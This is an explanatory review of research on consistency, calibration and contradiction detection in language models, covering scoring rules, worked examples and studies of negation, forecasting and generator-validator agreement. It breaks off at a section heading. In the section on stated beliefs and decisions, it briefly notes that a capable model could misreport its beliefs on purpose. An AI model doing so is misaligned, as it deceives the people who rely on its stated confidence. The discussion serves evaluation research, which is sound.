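# Self-consistency, contradiction detection and calibrated uncertainty in language models

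## What consistency and calibration mean and how they are measured

A large language model is a computer program that continues a passage of text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that their developers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Their false answers read as fluently as their true ones, so researchers have looked for signs of reliability in the models' own behaviour. Some ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers. Others search a model's output for statements that cannot both be true, or have the model attach a probability to each answer and then count, for example, how many of the answers it rated 80% likely were right.

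A model is consistent when its answers to the same question, or to logically related questions, agree. It is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives at 70% confidence are correct. A model contradicts itself when it makes two claims that cannot both be true and retracts neither. Research on consistency and calibration also covers abstention (declining to answer), how a model responds when a user disputes its answer, and whether it keeps the same character through a long conversation.

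### How a model produces an answer

A model handles text in tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Its input at any moment, the context, holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and whatever part of the current answer already exists. From the context the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. A standard function, the softmax, turns these scores into probabilities:

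$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case in which a customer-service model has the context "refund order please" and only four possible next tokens.

| Next token | Raw score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
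| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and operators usually get it by setting the temperature to 0. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so at a temperature of 1, in about 36% of runs this model would do something other than look up the order. With either method, the software appends the chosen token to the context and repeats the computation for the next one.

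The scores come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides into stages. In pre-training, developers run the model through a very large body of text, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) wherever it predicts badly. Post-training then turns the resulting base model into an assistant. Developers train it on chosen examples, reward outputs that people prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) and, in fields such as mathematics and programming, reward results that a program can verify. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction training and RLHF make their calibration worse even where accuracy improves.

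Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without written reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube" and then wrote a line-by-line defence of it. A reasoning system listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the riddle and chose the coffee bean. The first system had already written the wrong answer when it generated its explanation, and the explanation continued from that answer.

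### Why the same question gets different answers

Sampling causes most of the variation that users see. Greedy decoding should remove the variation, but in practice some remains. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, explains that the usual cause is rounding. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in one batch. The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is, and it can change the order in which the chip adds.

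Thinking Machines gave the model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". When the model used arithmetic routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

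This kind of noise matters only when two tokens have similar probabilities. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured it across several models and chips and found a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1, but a significant one between 0.2 and 0.8. The noise also seldom changes whether a short answer is right. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models, including GPT-4.1-Mini, with greedy decoding on 6,596 phrasings of 902 school mathematics problems. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of outcomes switched between right and wrong, about equally often in each direction.

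Small differences between runs can grow in longer tasks, because an early token can decide which tool a model calls or which file it opens. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a test of models that operate a scientific simulator, GPT-5.1 went through 200 questions four times and got 59% of them right on some runs and wrong on others. The two experiments differ in task, model and number of runs, so the gap between 2% and 59% does not measure the effect of task length alone. Still, the 59% result shows that one run of a tool-using model may be weak evidence of whether it would get a given question right again.

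The same process also causes contradictions in another way. Within one conversation, the earlier answers are part of the context and influence every new token, but no step compares each new sentence with the old ones and rejects it if they clash. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) explains that an ordinary model also cannot revise a token after sampling it, so inconsistencies carry forward. (Diffusion text models, which are less common, fill in a whole passage in several rounds and can replace earlier words.) An ordinary model can only append a correction. *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* (2026) gives an example, a sentence about the German city of Braunschweig whose first half was wrong about the river there and whose second half contradicted the first. A chain of thought can include a check of earlier statements, but that check is also generated text and can be wrong.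 Separate conversations share no context, so unless the product adds a memory, only the model's weights connect the answers.

### Correctness, consistency, calibration and discrimination

An answer is correct if it matches the facts. Consistency describes several answers together, and a model can be consistent while being wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) scores consistency on a task as $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs in which the model succeeds. The score is 0 for a model that succeeds half the time and 1 for a model that always succeeds or always fails.

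Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model gives consistently. For each question that a model got wrong under greedy decoding, they sampled 15 more answers at a temperature of 0.5 and called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. They tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied from sample to sample, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors also tend to be specific to one model. Llama 3.1-70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

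Those models date from 2024, but newer models also fail persistently, although the evidence is less exact. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* found that GPT-5.1 got 40 of the 200 simulator questions wrong in all four runs, but this count shows only whether each answer was right, not whether the model repeated the same wrong answer. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Flash's overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 percentage points over repeated runs, and warned against treating this stability as correctness. A stable overall score is also weaker evidence of consistency than stable answers, because a model can get one more question right and another wrong without changing its score.

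Researchers can measure consistency without an answer key. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, asked seven frontier models for the probability of an event and, in separate calls, for the probabilities of the hidden circumstances behind it. The laws of probability determine how these numbers must fit together, whatever the truth is. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to distinguish two causes of inconsistency. If the inconsistency changes direction between wordings, the answers are merely unstable and averaging will help. If it persists in every wording, this suggests that the model's judgements conflict.

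Measuring calibration or discrimination requires both an answer key and a measure of confidence. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy, so answers given 70% confidence should be right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Even specialists confuse the two. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense compare two models that are both right 90% of the time, one of which flags its errors with lower confidence, and attribute the difference to calibration. But by their own definition, a model with that accuracy would be perfectly calibrated if it gave every answer 90% confidence, and it would flag no errors. The model that flags its errors is more useful because it has better discrimination.

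### Where the confidence comes from

A model offers several kinds of confidence. One is the probability of the answer as a piece of text, which is the product of its token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the tokens of the answer. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, so researchers often take the $n$-th root, which here gives 0.9. A deeper problem is that the product is the probability of a particular wording. In the Feynman experiment, "Queens, New York" and "New York City" must have been almost equally probable, since rounding tipped the choice between them, and both are true. It would be a mistake to read the resulting middling probability as doubt about the birthplace. Semantic entropy is meant to avoid this problem by measuring the spread of sampled answers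 after grouping those with the same meaning.

Stated confidence is a probability that the model writes in its answer. Researchers can use it with any commercial model, even if the developer does not release token probabilities. Hedges and refusals are a third signal, which users see most often. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that a model can be well calibrated in its token probabilities and badly calibrated in its stated confidence, or the reverse, so a calibration figure means little unless readers know which signal the researchers scored.

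### The standard scores

All the usual scores take as input, for each of $N$ answers, a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, by confidence. In each bin $B_m$ it takes the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers, and it averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

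$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score uses no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose an answer has a probability $q$ of being right and the model reports $p$. The expected score is

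$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

and this is smallest when $p = q$. Squaring matters here. With the plain difference $|p - y|$ in place of the square, and $q = 0.7$, an honest report of 70% costs 0.42 on average and a report of 100% costs only 0.30, so the rule would reward exaggeration.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the share of bets one would win by drawing one right answer and one wrong answer at random and betting that the right one has the higher confidence. A tie counts as half a win. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so subtracting ten points from each of them doesn't change it.

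### Ten answers, three models

Suppose three models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A assigns 90% confidence to every answer, and Model B assigns 70%. Model C assigns 95% to its right answers and 20% to its wrong ones.

| Model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on all ten | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 70% on all ten | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| C | 95% on the seven right, 20% on the three wrong | 0.095 | 0.014 | 1 |

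A's answers fall into one bin, where the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.20. Its Brier score is (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.25, the same as if it had given every answer 50% confidence. B has no gap, and its Brier score is lower, at (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²)/10 = 0.21. C's confidence is 0.05 too low on its seven right answers and 0.20 too high on its three wrong ones, which gives an ECE of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.095 and a Brier score of (7 × 0.05² + 3 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.01375.

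B has the best ECE of the three, 0, because it reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Any model can do this. But since B's confidence is always the same, its user can only accept all ten answers or check all ten. A user of C who checks every answer below 50% confidence will find all the errors without checking any correct answers.

The Brier score ranks C first because it also responds to discrimination. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The uncertainty term depends only on the share of right answers, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three models. The Brier score equals this term plus the squared calibration gaps (0.04 for A, 0 for B, 0.01375 for C) minus the resolution, which is the squared distance of each group's accuracy from the overall 70%, weighted by group size. Resolution is 0 for A and B, whose answers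 form a single group. For C it is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which cancels the uncertainty term.

The choice of bins can change ECE even when the answers stay the same, because errors in opposite directions offset each other within a bin. If all ten of C's answers were in a single bin, the average confidence would be 0.725 and the accuracy 0.7, so ECE would drop from 0.095 to 0.025.

When the goal is to decide which answers to check, poor discrimination is harder to repair than poor calibration. A model that gave 99% confidence to its right answers and 98% to its wrong ones would be poorly calibrated but have a perfect AUROC. An operator with past answers to learn from could set a threshold between the two numbers or rescale them. Rescaling can't help B, because B gives its right and wrong answers the same confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful than calibration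 for deployment, and they have a point, because a user who took the 99% and 98% at face value would accept every answer.

Brier scores need a baseline too. On questions with four options, a model that guesses at random and reports 25% confidence scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. In *Confidence Bench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 200 such questions to 15 models, and five scored worse than this. They also conclude that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the comparison is weak because Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the highest accuracy at 82.7%, had the same Brier score as Claude Opus 4.6 to three decimals (0.103). The Brier score also doesn't measure calibration alone. Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the lowest score even though its confidence was below its accuracy on all four types of question. Greater accuracy alone also lowers the score: a model that is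 right 95% of the time and always reports 95% scores 0.0475, compared with B's 0.21, but is no better at flagging its errors.

Developers rarely publish these figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of capability and safety results but no calibration scores. They acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

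## Whether answers to related questions agree with one another

If two answers contradict each other, a researcher can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the right answer. Consistency tests use this fact. They ask a model logically related questions in separate conversations, so that no answer influences another, and check whether the answers are consistent. A test may reword a question, ask about both a claim and its negation, ask for several probabilities that must together satisfy a mathematical rule, or have the model judge an answer it gave earlier. Detecting contradictions within a single text requires different methods.

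### Rewordings

In a rewording test, researchers ask a model the same question in different words and count a changed answer as a violation. Sampling alone also changes answers, so they need to know how much answers change when they repeat the question word for word. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with medical cases in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. They asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout how likely it was that a patient had a certain condition, then asked again with a prompt stating that answers would be scored by squared error. This information should not change the answer, because squared error rewards honest reports. The new prompt moved the probabilities about as much as a plain repeat did for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, but substantially more for Llama-4 Scout.

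A rewording can also change a question's logical form without changing its meaning. If exactly one of the labels X, Y and Z applies to a text, "the label is not X" means the same as "the label is either Y or Z". In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave both forms to Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and to Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model with public weights. The two probabilities differed by 0.06 on average for Jev and 0.11 for Qwen3.8-27B. When the researchers sent Jev the same request twice, its answers differed by only 0.012.

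### A claim and its negation

The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, so the size of a violation is how far their sum is from 1. Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off, on 100 pairs of sentences and 60 medical research questions. In each pair, the second sentence may follow from the first, contradict it or do neither. The passages accompanying each medical question may answer it with yes, no or maybe. For each of the three possible labels, they asked the model whether it was true that the label applied and, in a separate request, whether it was true that the label did not apply. They recorded both the model's token probability for "yes" and its stated confidence.

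| System | Average distance from 1 | Pairs off by more than 0.1 | "Yes" to both (of 480) | "No" to both (of 480) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probability | 0.293 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated confidence | 0.122 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |

Random variation between Jev's requests would alone produce a distance of only about 0.013, so most of its inconsistency is real. The inconsistency also occurs mainly when Jev is unsure. The average distance was 0.142 when Jev gave the claim a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when the probability was within 0.1 of 0 or 1. Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities were about equally inconsistent at every level of confidence.

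The same Qwen model erred in opposite directions depending on how the researchers measured its probabilities. Its token probabilities for a claim and its negation added up to less than 1. On the sentence pairs, they averaged 0.11 for the statement that the second sentence follows from the first and 0.42 for the denial of that statement. The model's stated confidences added up to slightly more than 1. The result of a negation test therefore depends on the measurement method as well as the model.

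One model tested with its reasoning off is too little evidence to generalise from. Li and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills in which GPT-5's probabilities for a claim and its negation were almost perfectly consistent. They also cite an audit of Jev in which negating a claim produced errors no larger than paraphrasing it did, so part of the inconsistency may come from sensitivity to wording.

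When there are three labels, their separate probabilities must also add up to 1. Jev's added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Since exactly one label applies to each item, the average probability should be 0.333, but Jev's was 0.380. This excess of 0.047 is counted once in the sum for a claim and its negation and three times in the sum for three labels, so the error grows from about 0.05 to 0.14. Anyone who asks Jev about several options one at a time will therefore get a total probability that is too high. Jev can also take all the options in a single question and return probabilities that add up to 1, but these differ from its yes/no probabilities by 0.09 on average.

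### Forecasts and guaranteed losses

Consistency checks suit forecasts especially well because the outcome may not be known for years. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.6, and would buy bets at those prices, each paying 1 if it wins. It would pay 1.30 for the two bets and get back exactly 1 whether or not the event happened. A trader who sold it both bets would make a riskless profit of 0.30, which economists call arbitrage.

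Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, looked for logical inconsistencies in tasks that had no answer key. Potash recounts that Paleka and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned such checks into scores based on arbitrage. According to the review of earlier work in *Beyond Calibration*, model forecasts failed checks of negation and monotonicity, the rule that a broader event cannot be less likely than a narrower one it contains. For example, an election win by any margin is at least as likely as a win by ten points. The 2023 and 2025 papers predate the current frontier models.

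### The law of total probability

Probabilities that depend on an uncertain circumstance must also fit together. Let A be a late delivery and B a strike at the supplier. If P(B) is 0.3, the chance of a late delivery is 0.9 with a strike, and the chance without one is 0.4, then

$$P(A) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B) + P(\text{not } B)\,P(A \mid \text{not } B) = 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.4 = 0.55$$

A model that gives these three numbers and then puts P(A) at 0.65 is inconsistent by 0.10. The check doesn't show which number is wrong, because either lowering P(A) to 0.55 or raising P(B) to 0.5 would remove the inconsistency.

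Potash's *Latent Coherence* (October 2026) applied this law to seven frontier models. The study was prompted by Scientist AI, LawZero's proposal for a safe system built on a predictor whose training penalises inconsistent probabilities. Potash wanted to know how consistent ordinary models are without such training. In his items, the model has to infer the uncertain circumstance from records in the prompt.

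He wrote four families of items. In the source family, news sources with track records report on a claim, and the hidden fact is whether one of them is careful or careless. One item is about whether a textile plant will close. Based on the track records, the probability that a certain newspaper is careful is 0.258. The probability of closure is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall probability must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Items in the diagnostic family give the inspection log of a machine with one of three faults. For the HoVer family, he took claims from the fact-checking dataset of that name and split each into parts that must all be true. He also replaced the real names with invented ones so that models cannot answer from memory. The hidden fact in these items is whether a linking part is true or whether a source is careful.

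Questions in the causal family are about what would happen if someone imposed a treatment. In one item, 59.8% of slow-charged batteries kept their capacity, but technicians had mostly slow-charged batteries from a newer production line, which kept their capacity more often under slow charging than batteries from the older line. Weighting each line's success rate under slow charging by its share of all the batteries gives the right answer for imposed slow charging: 0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 0.526.

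Every family except the causal one has two versions, one that states every probability and one that uses verbal descriptions such as "usually". Each model answered 1,590 prompts. Potash compared the direct answer for P(A) with the value that the model's other answers implied, and expressed the gap in log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which give more weight to differences near 0 and 1. Near 50%, a gap of 0.1 in log-odds is about 2.5 percentage points. In the delivery example, the gap between 0.65 and 0.55 is 0.42 in log-odds.

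### Rewording noise and persistent incoherence

Potash asked 60 of the items in three wordings to separate unstable answers from conflicting judgements. Gaps of +0.4, −0.4 and 0 on one question average out to nothing, whereas gaps of +0.4, +0.3 and +0.5 survive rewording. He wrote the gap on question $i$ in wording $k$ as $r_{ik} = \mu_i + e_{ik}$, where $\mu_i$ is the persistent part and $e_{ik}$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging over three wordings still leaves a third of the noise variance, so he subtracted it:

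$$\text{persistent part} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar r_i^{\,2} - \frac{\hat\sigma^2}{3}}$$

Here $\bar r_i$ is the average gap over the three wordings, $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated noise variance, and a negative value under the root counts as zero. Because the models answered each wording only once, the noise also includes sampling variation.

| Model | Average gap, log-odds | Average gap, points | Persistent part (95% interval) | Rewording noise | Reasoning tokens per answer |
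|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0–0.14) | 0.34 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0–0.32) | 0.51 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0–0.25) | 0.53 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 | 1,100 |

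GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the smallest average gaps, and the difference between them could be due to chance. Both were significantly more coherent than Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM 5.3 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Gemini and GLM had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while much of Gemini's inconsistency persisted. DeepSeek V4-Pro was almost exact on most items and far off on a few. Those few weigh heavily in the persistent part of its inconsistency, which is calculated from squared gaps.

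The intervals are wide because the figures for persistent inconsistency rest on only 57 items. The data establish a small persistent inconsistency in GPT-6.1 Sol but not in Claude Opus 5.5, whose answers are noisier, so Opus could still have the larger inconsistency.

Inconsistency appeared mainly where models had to judge rather than calculate. On source and diagnostic items with every number stated, no model's average gap exceeded 0.055. On HoVer items with verbal descriptions, the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. Vague wording alone doesn't explain the larger gaps, since the same two models had gaps of only 0.075 and 0.110 on diagnostic items with verbal descriptions. There was also almost no inconsistency on the causal items, except that DeepSeek and GLM each gave the observed success rate on one battery item that asked about an imposed treatment.

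The gap is useful as a warning because, in every model, larger gaps went with larger errors against the true probability, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, since two numbers far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But a user can't tell from the gap alone which number to trust. When gaps were large, Gemini's direct answer was usually less accurate than the value implied by its other answers, while the reverse was true for Haiku and DeepSeek.

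Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence. The two most coherent models used the fewest reasoning tokens, but models differ in many other ways, and Potash did not run them all at the same effort setting. Comparing the three wordings of a question within one model is more informative. Wordings that led to longer reasoning produced answers that were neither more nor less coherent, with correlations between −0.08 and +0.13, all compatible with zero. This comparison covers only variation in reasoning length at one effort setting, so it does not show whether a higher setting would help.

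Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, estimated probabilities from models' internal activations instead of asking the models for them. In 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, they trained probes, classifiers that read these activations, to estimate how likely the model considers a statement to be true, false or neither. They did the same for conditional statements of the form "Given x, P". These probabilities needed a median adjustment of only 0.015 to 0.062, depending on the subject, to become coherent. The probes learn from labelled examples, which weakens this result as evidence about the models. Yamin and colleagues point out that the labels add outside information, so it is hard to treat a probe's output as the model's own belief.

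### An answer and the model's later judgement of it

In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered that 7 + 8 is 15, but when asked whether "7+8=15" was true or false, it replied "False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) tests for this kind of inconsistency with a generator prompt, which asks for an answer, and a validator prompt, which asks the same model whether that answer is right. A model that always approved its own answers would otherwise get a perfect score, so the researchers varied which reply counts as consistent. On some tasks, the generator prompt asked for either a right answer or a deliberately wrong one, and the validator had to tell which it was. On others, the model had to pick out its own answer from two options in random order. Random guessing would score 50% on both kinds of task.

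GPT-3.5 was consistent 79% of the time, GPT-4 76% and the open model Alpaca-30B 60%. GPT-4 scored 95% on trivia questions but only 52% on a task that asked it to write in character but gave it an assignment that conflicted with the character's beliefs. In one example from that task, a model playing an advocate of gun control wrote in favour of the right to bear arms, and the validator attributed the text to an opponent of gun control. The two answers counted as inconsistent, even though the validator was right. These models are now old, but the test design still applies.

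The same researchers then trained Alpaca-30B, without any labelled data, on only those pairs in which its answer and its judgement agreed. Consistency rose from 60% to 93%, answer quality improved by 16%, and the accuracy of the judgements improved by 6.3%. The reasoning is that an answer is more likely to be right when both procedures support it, but the filter also keeps mistakes that the model confirms.

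*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. It measures the correlation between a model's log-odds of generating a candidate answer and its log-odds of saying "yes" when asked whether that answer is correct, across many candidates, including ones the model would rarely produce. For the prompt "Olives are a kind of", Gemma-2-2B's most likely next word was "fruit", yet it answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit. The overall correlation on such category questions was 0.76, compared with only 0.19 for correct answers to trivia questions.

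Perfect correlation between generator and validator may be the wrong goal. A poodle is both a dog and a mammal, so a validator should accept both answers. But a generator completing a sentence about poodles has to divide probability between the two words, so a low probability for "mammal" does not necessarily indicate uncertainty about whether poodles are mammals.

RankAlign's training method takes two candidates, of which the generator considers one ($w$) more likely than the other ($l$), and pushes the validator towards the same order by minimising

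$$-\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(u_w - u_l)\bigr)$$

Here $u$ is the validator's log-probability of "yes", $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how sharply the loss responds. The method raised the correlation by 0.32 on average. On category questions the correlation reached 0.94, with little loss of accuracy. The trivia results for Gemma-2-2B were much worse. The first token of the right answer was among the model's 100 most likely tokens for 89% of questions before training and 45% after. The validator accepted 64% of right answers before training and 40% after. The Gemma results show that a model can become more consistent and less accurate at once, though this isn't inevitable, since training had little effect on how well two Llama models generated answers.

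### Stated beliefs and decisions

A model's stated probabilities could all agree with one another and still be unrelated to what it does. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked for a probability in one conversation and a decision in another. They used four diagnosis tasks (heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children) and let the model diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Their tests don't assume how much weight the model gives to a missed diagnosis.

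If the stated probability includes all the model's information about the patient, the decision should add no information about the true diagnosis. But if, among patients to whom a model assigns 30%, those it diagnoses as ill turn out to be ill more often than those it clears, its decisions reflect information missing from the stated probability. This happened in all 16 combinations of task and model, counting GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort separately. The effect was usually small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and for DeepSeek-R1, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout.

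A model should also be more likely to treat the patient as ill when its stated probability rises. This clearly happened in 9 of the 16 combinations. In 6 the evidence was too weak to show a steady shift, and Llama-4 Scout broke the rule on the fever task. The researchers also tested the law of total probability by withholding or revealing patient details. The models were typically much less coherent than a statistical baseline fitted to the true probabilities, and those that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one. Yamin and colleagues take a pass on the decision tests to mean only that the tests did not refute the stated belief, since a capable model could misreport its beliefs on purpose.

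### Consistency without commitment

A model can pass many of these tests by giving uninformative answers. Li, He and Li acknowledge that in the three-label experiment, a system that gave every label 1/3 and every negation 2/3 would satisfy every check. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, make this objection to consistency scores in general. They gave small open models 204 sets of premises and asked whether a conclusion followed and, separately, whether its negation followed. They call the sum of the two "yes" probabilities the commitment score. Only a score above 1 counts as a violation, because "no" is the right answer to both questions when the premises imply neither the conclusion nor its negation. They count a model as giving a definite answer if one of the probabilities is at least 0.60 and exceeds the other by at least 0.10.

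| Model | Average commitment score | Items with a definite answer | Right among those | Items with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.115 | 7.4% | 80.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.674 | 30.9% | 50.8% | 46.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.529 | 39.6% | 53.8% | 36.7% |
| Phi-2 | 1.164 | 41.7% | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 1.698 | 79.4% | 34.6% | 100% |

Qwen2.5-3B would rank first on violations alone, although it gave a definite answer to only about 15 of the 204 items. Its commitment score of 0.115 means that it confidently answered "no" to both questions almost every time, though Mohammad and Hasan call this abstention. When the premises settle the matter, one of those answers is wrong. A test whose two probabilities must add up to exactly 1 would reveal this problem, as the negation test did for Qwen3.8-27B.

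Mohammad and Hasan conclude that models face a trade-off between consistency and commitment. Part of this result follows from their definitions, because a violation is a commitment score above 1. The trade-off isn't strict even in their data, where Llama-3.1-8B gave more definite answers than Qwen2.5-1.5B but had fewer violations. It isn't necessary in principle either, because a perfect reasoner would score 1 whenever the premises settled the question and 0 otherwise, and would never violate the rule.

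They propose reporting how often a model gives a definite answer, and how often those answers are right, alongside its consistency. The best results on frontier models are still good by that standard. A model that answered 50% to everything would pass Potash's test whenever the hidden fact had two possible states, but GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were also among the three models closest to the true probabilities. Jev's answers were also informative, since the label it rated most probable matched the reference label on 63.8% of items, compared with 56.3% for Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities.

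## Finding contradictions and errors in a text, including the model's own

In the tests described in the last section, researchers compared the answers. To find a contradiction without that help, a model must consider both claims together, recognize that they concern the same thing under the same conditions, determine that they cannot both be true, and say so even if nobody asked. For example, an object can be red on one side and not red on the other, but it cannot be entirely red and not red at the same time.

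Most experiments do part of the work of finding contradictions for the model. If the researcher gives it two sentences and asks whether they conflict, the model only has to judge them. With a long document, it also has to find the two claims. If the prompt never mentions contradictions, the experiment also tests whether the model points them out without being asked.

### Contradictions within one statement

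Small models can misjudge even a single sentence. Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, had Gemma 3 4B label 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (an open conceptual question). The model was better at detecting a problem than at identifying its type. It rejected 63 of the 68 problematic statements but called half of the 24 direct contradictions paradoxes. It also rejected 10 of the 17 coherent statements.

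Lee also trained a linear probe to separate coherent from incoherent statements using the model's internal activations. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the two classes, reached 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the model's own answers. The activations may therefore hold information that the model doesn't use in its answers. But the comparison favored the probe, because its training corrected for the unequal class sizes, while the model's tendency to reject statements lowered the model's score.

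### Contradictions in a document

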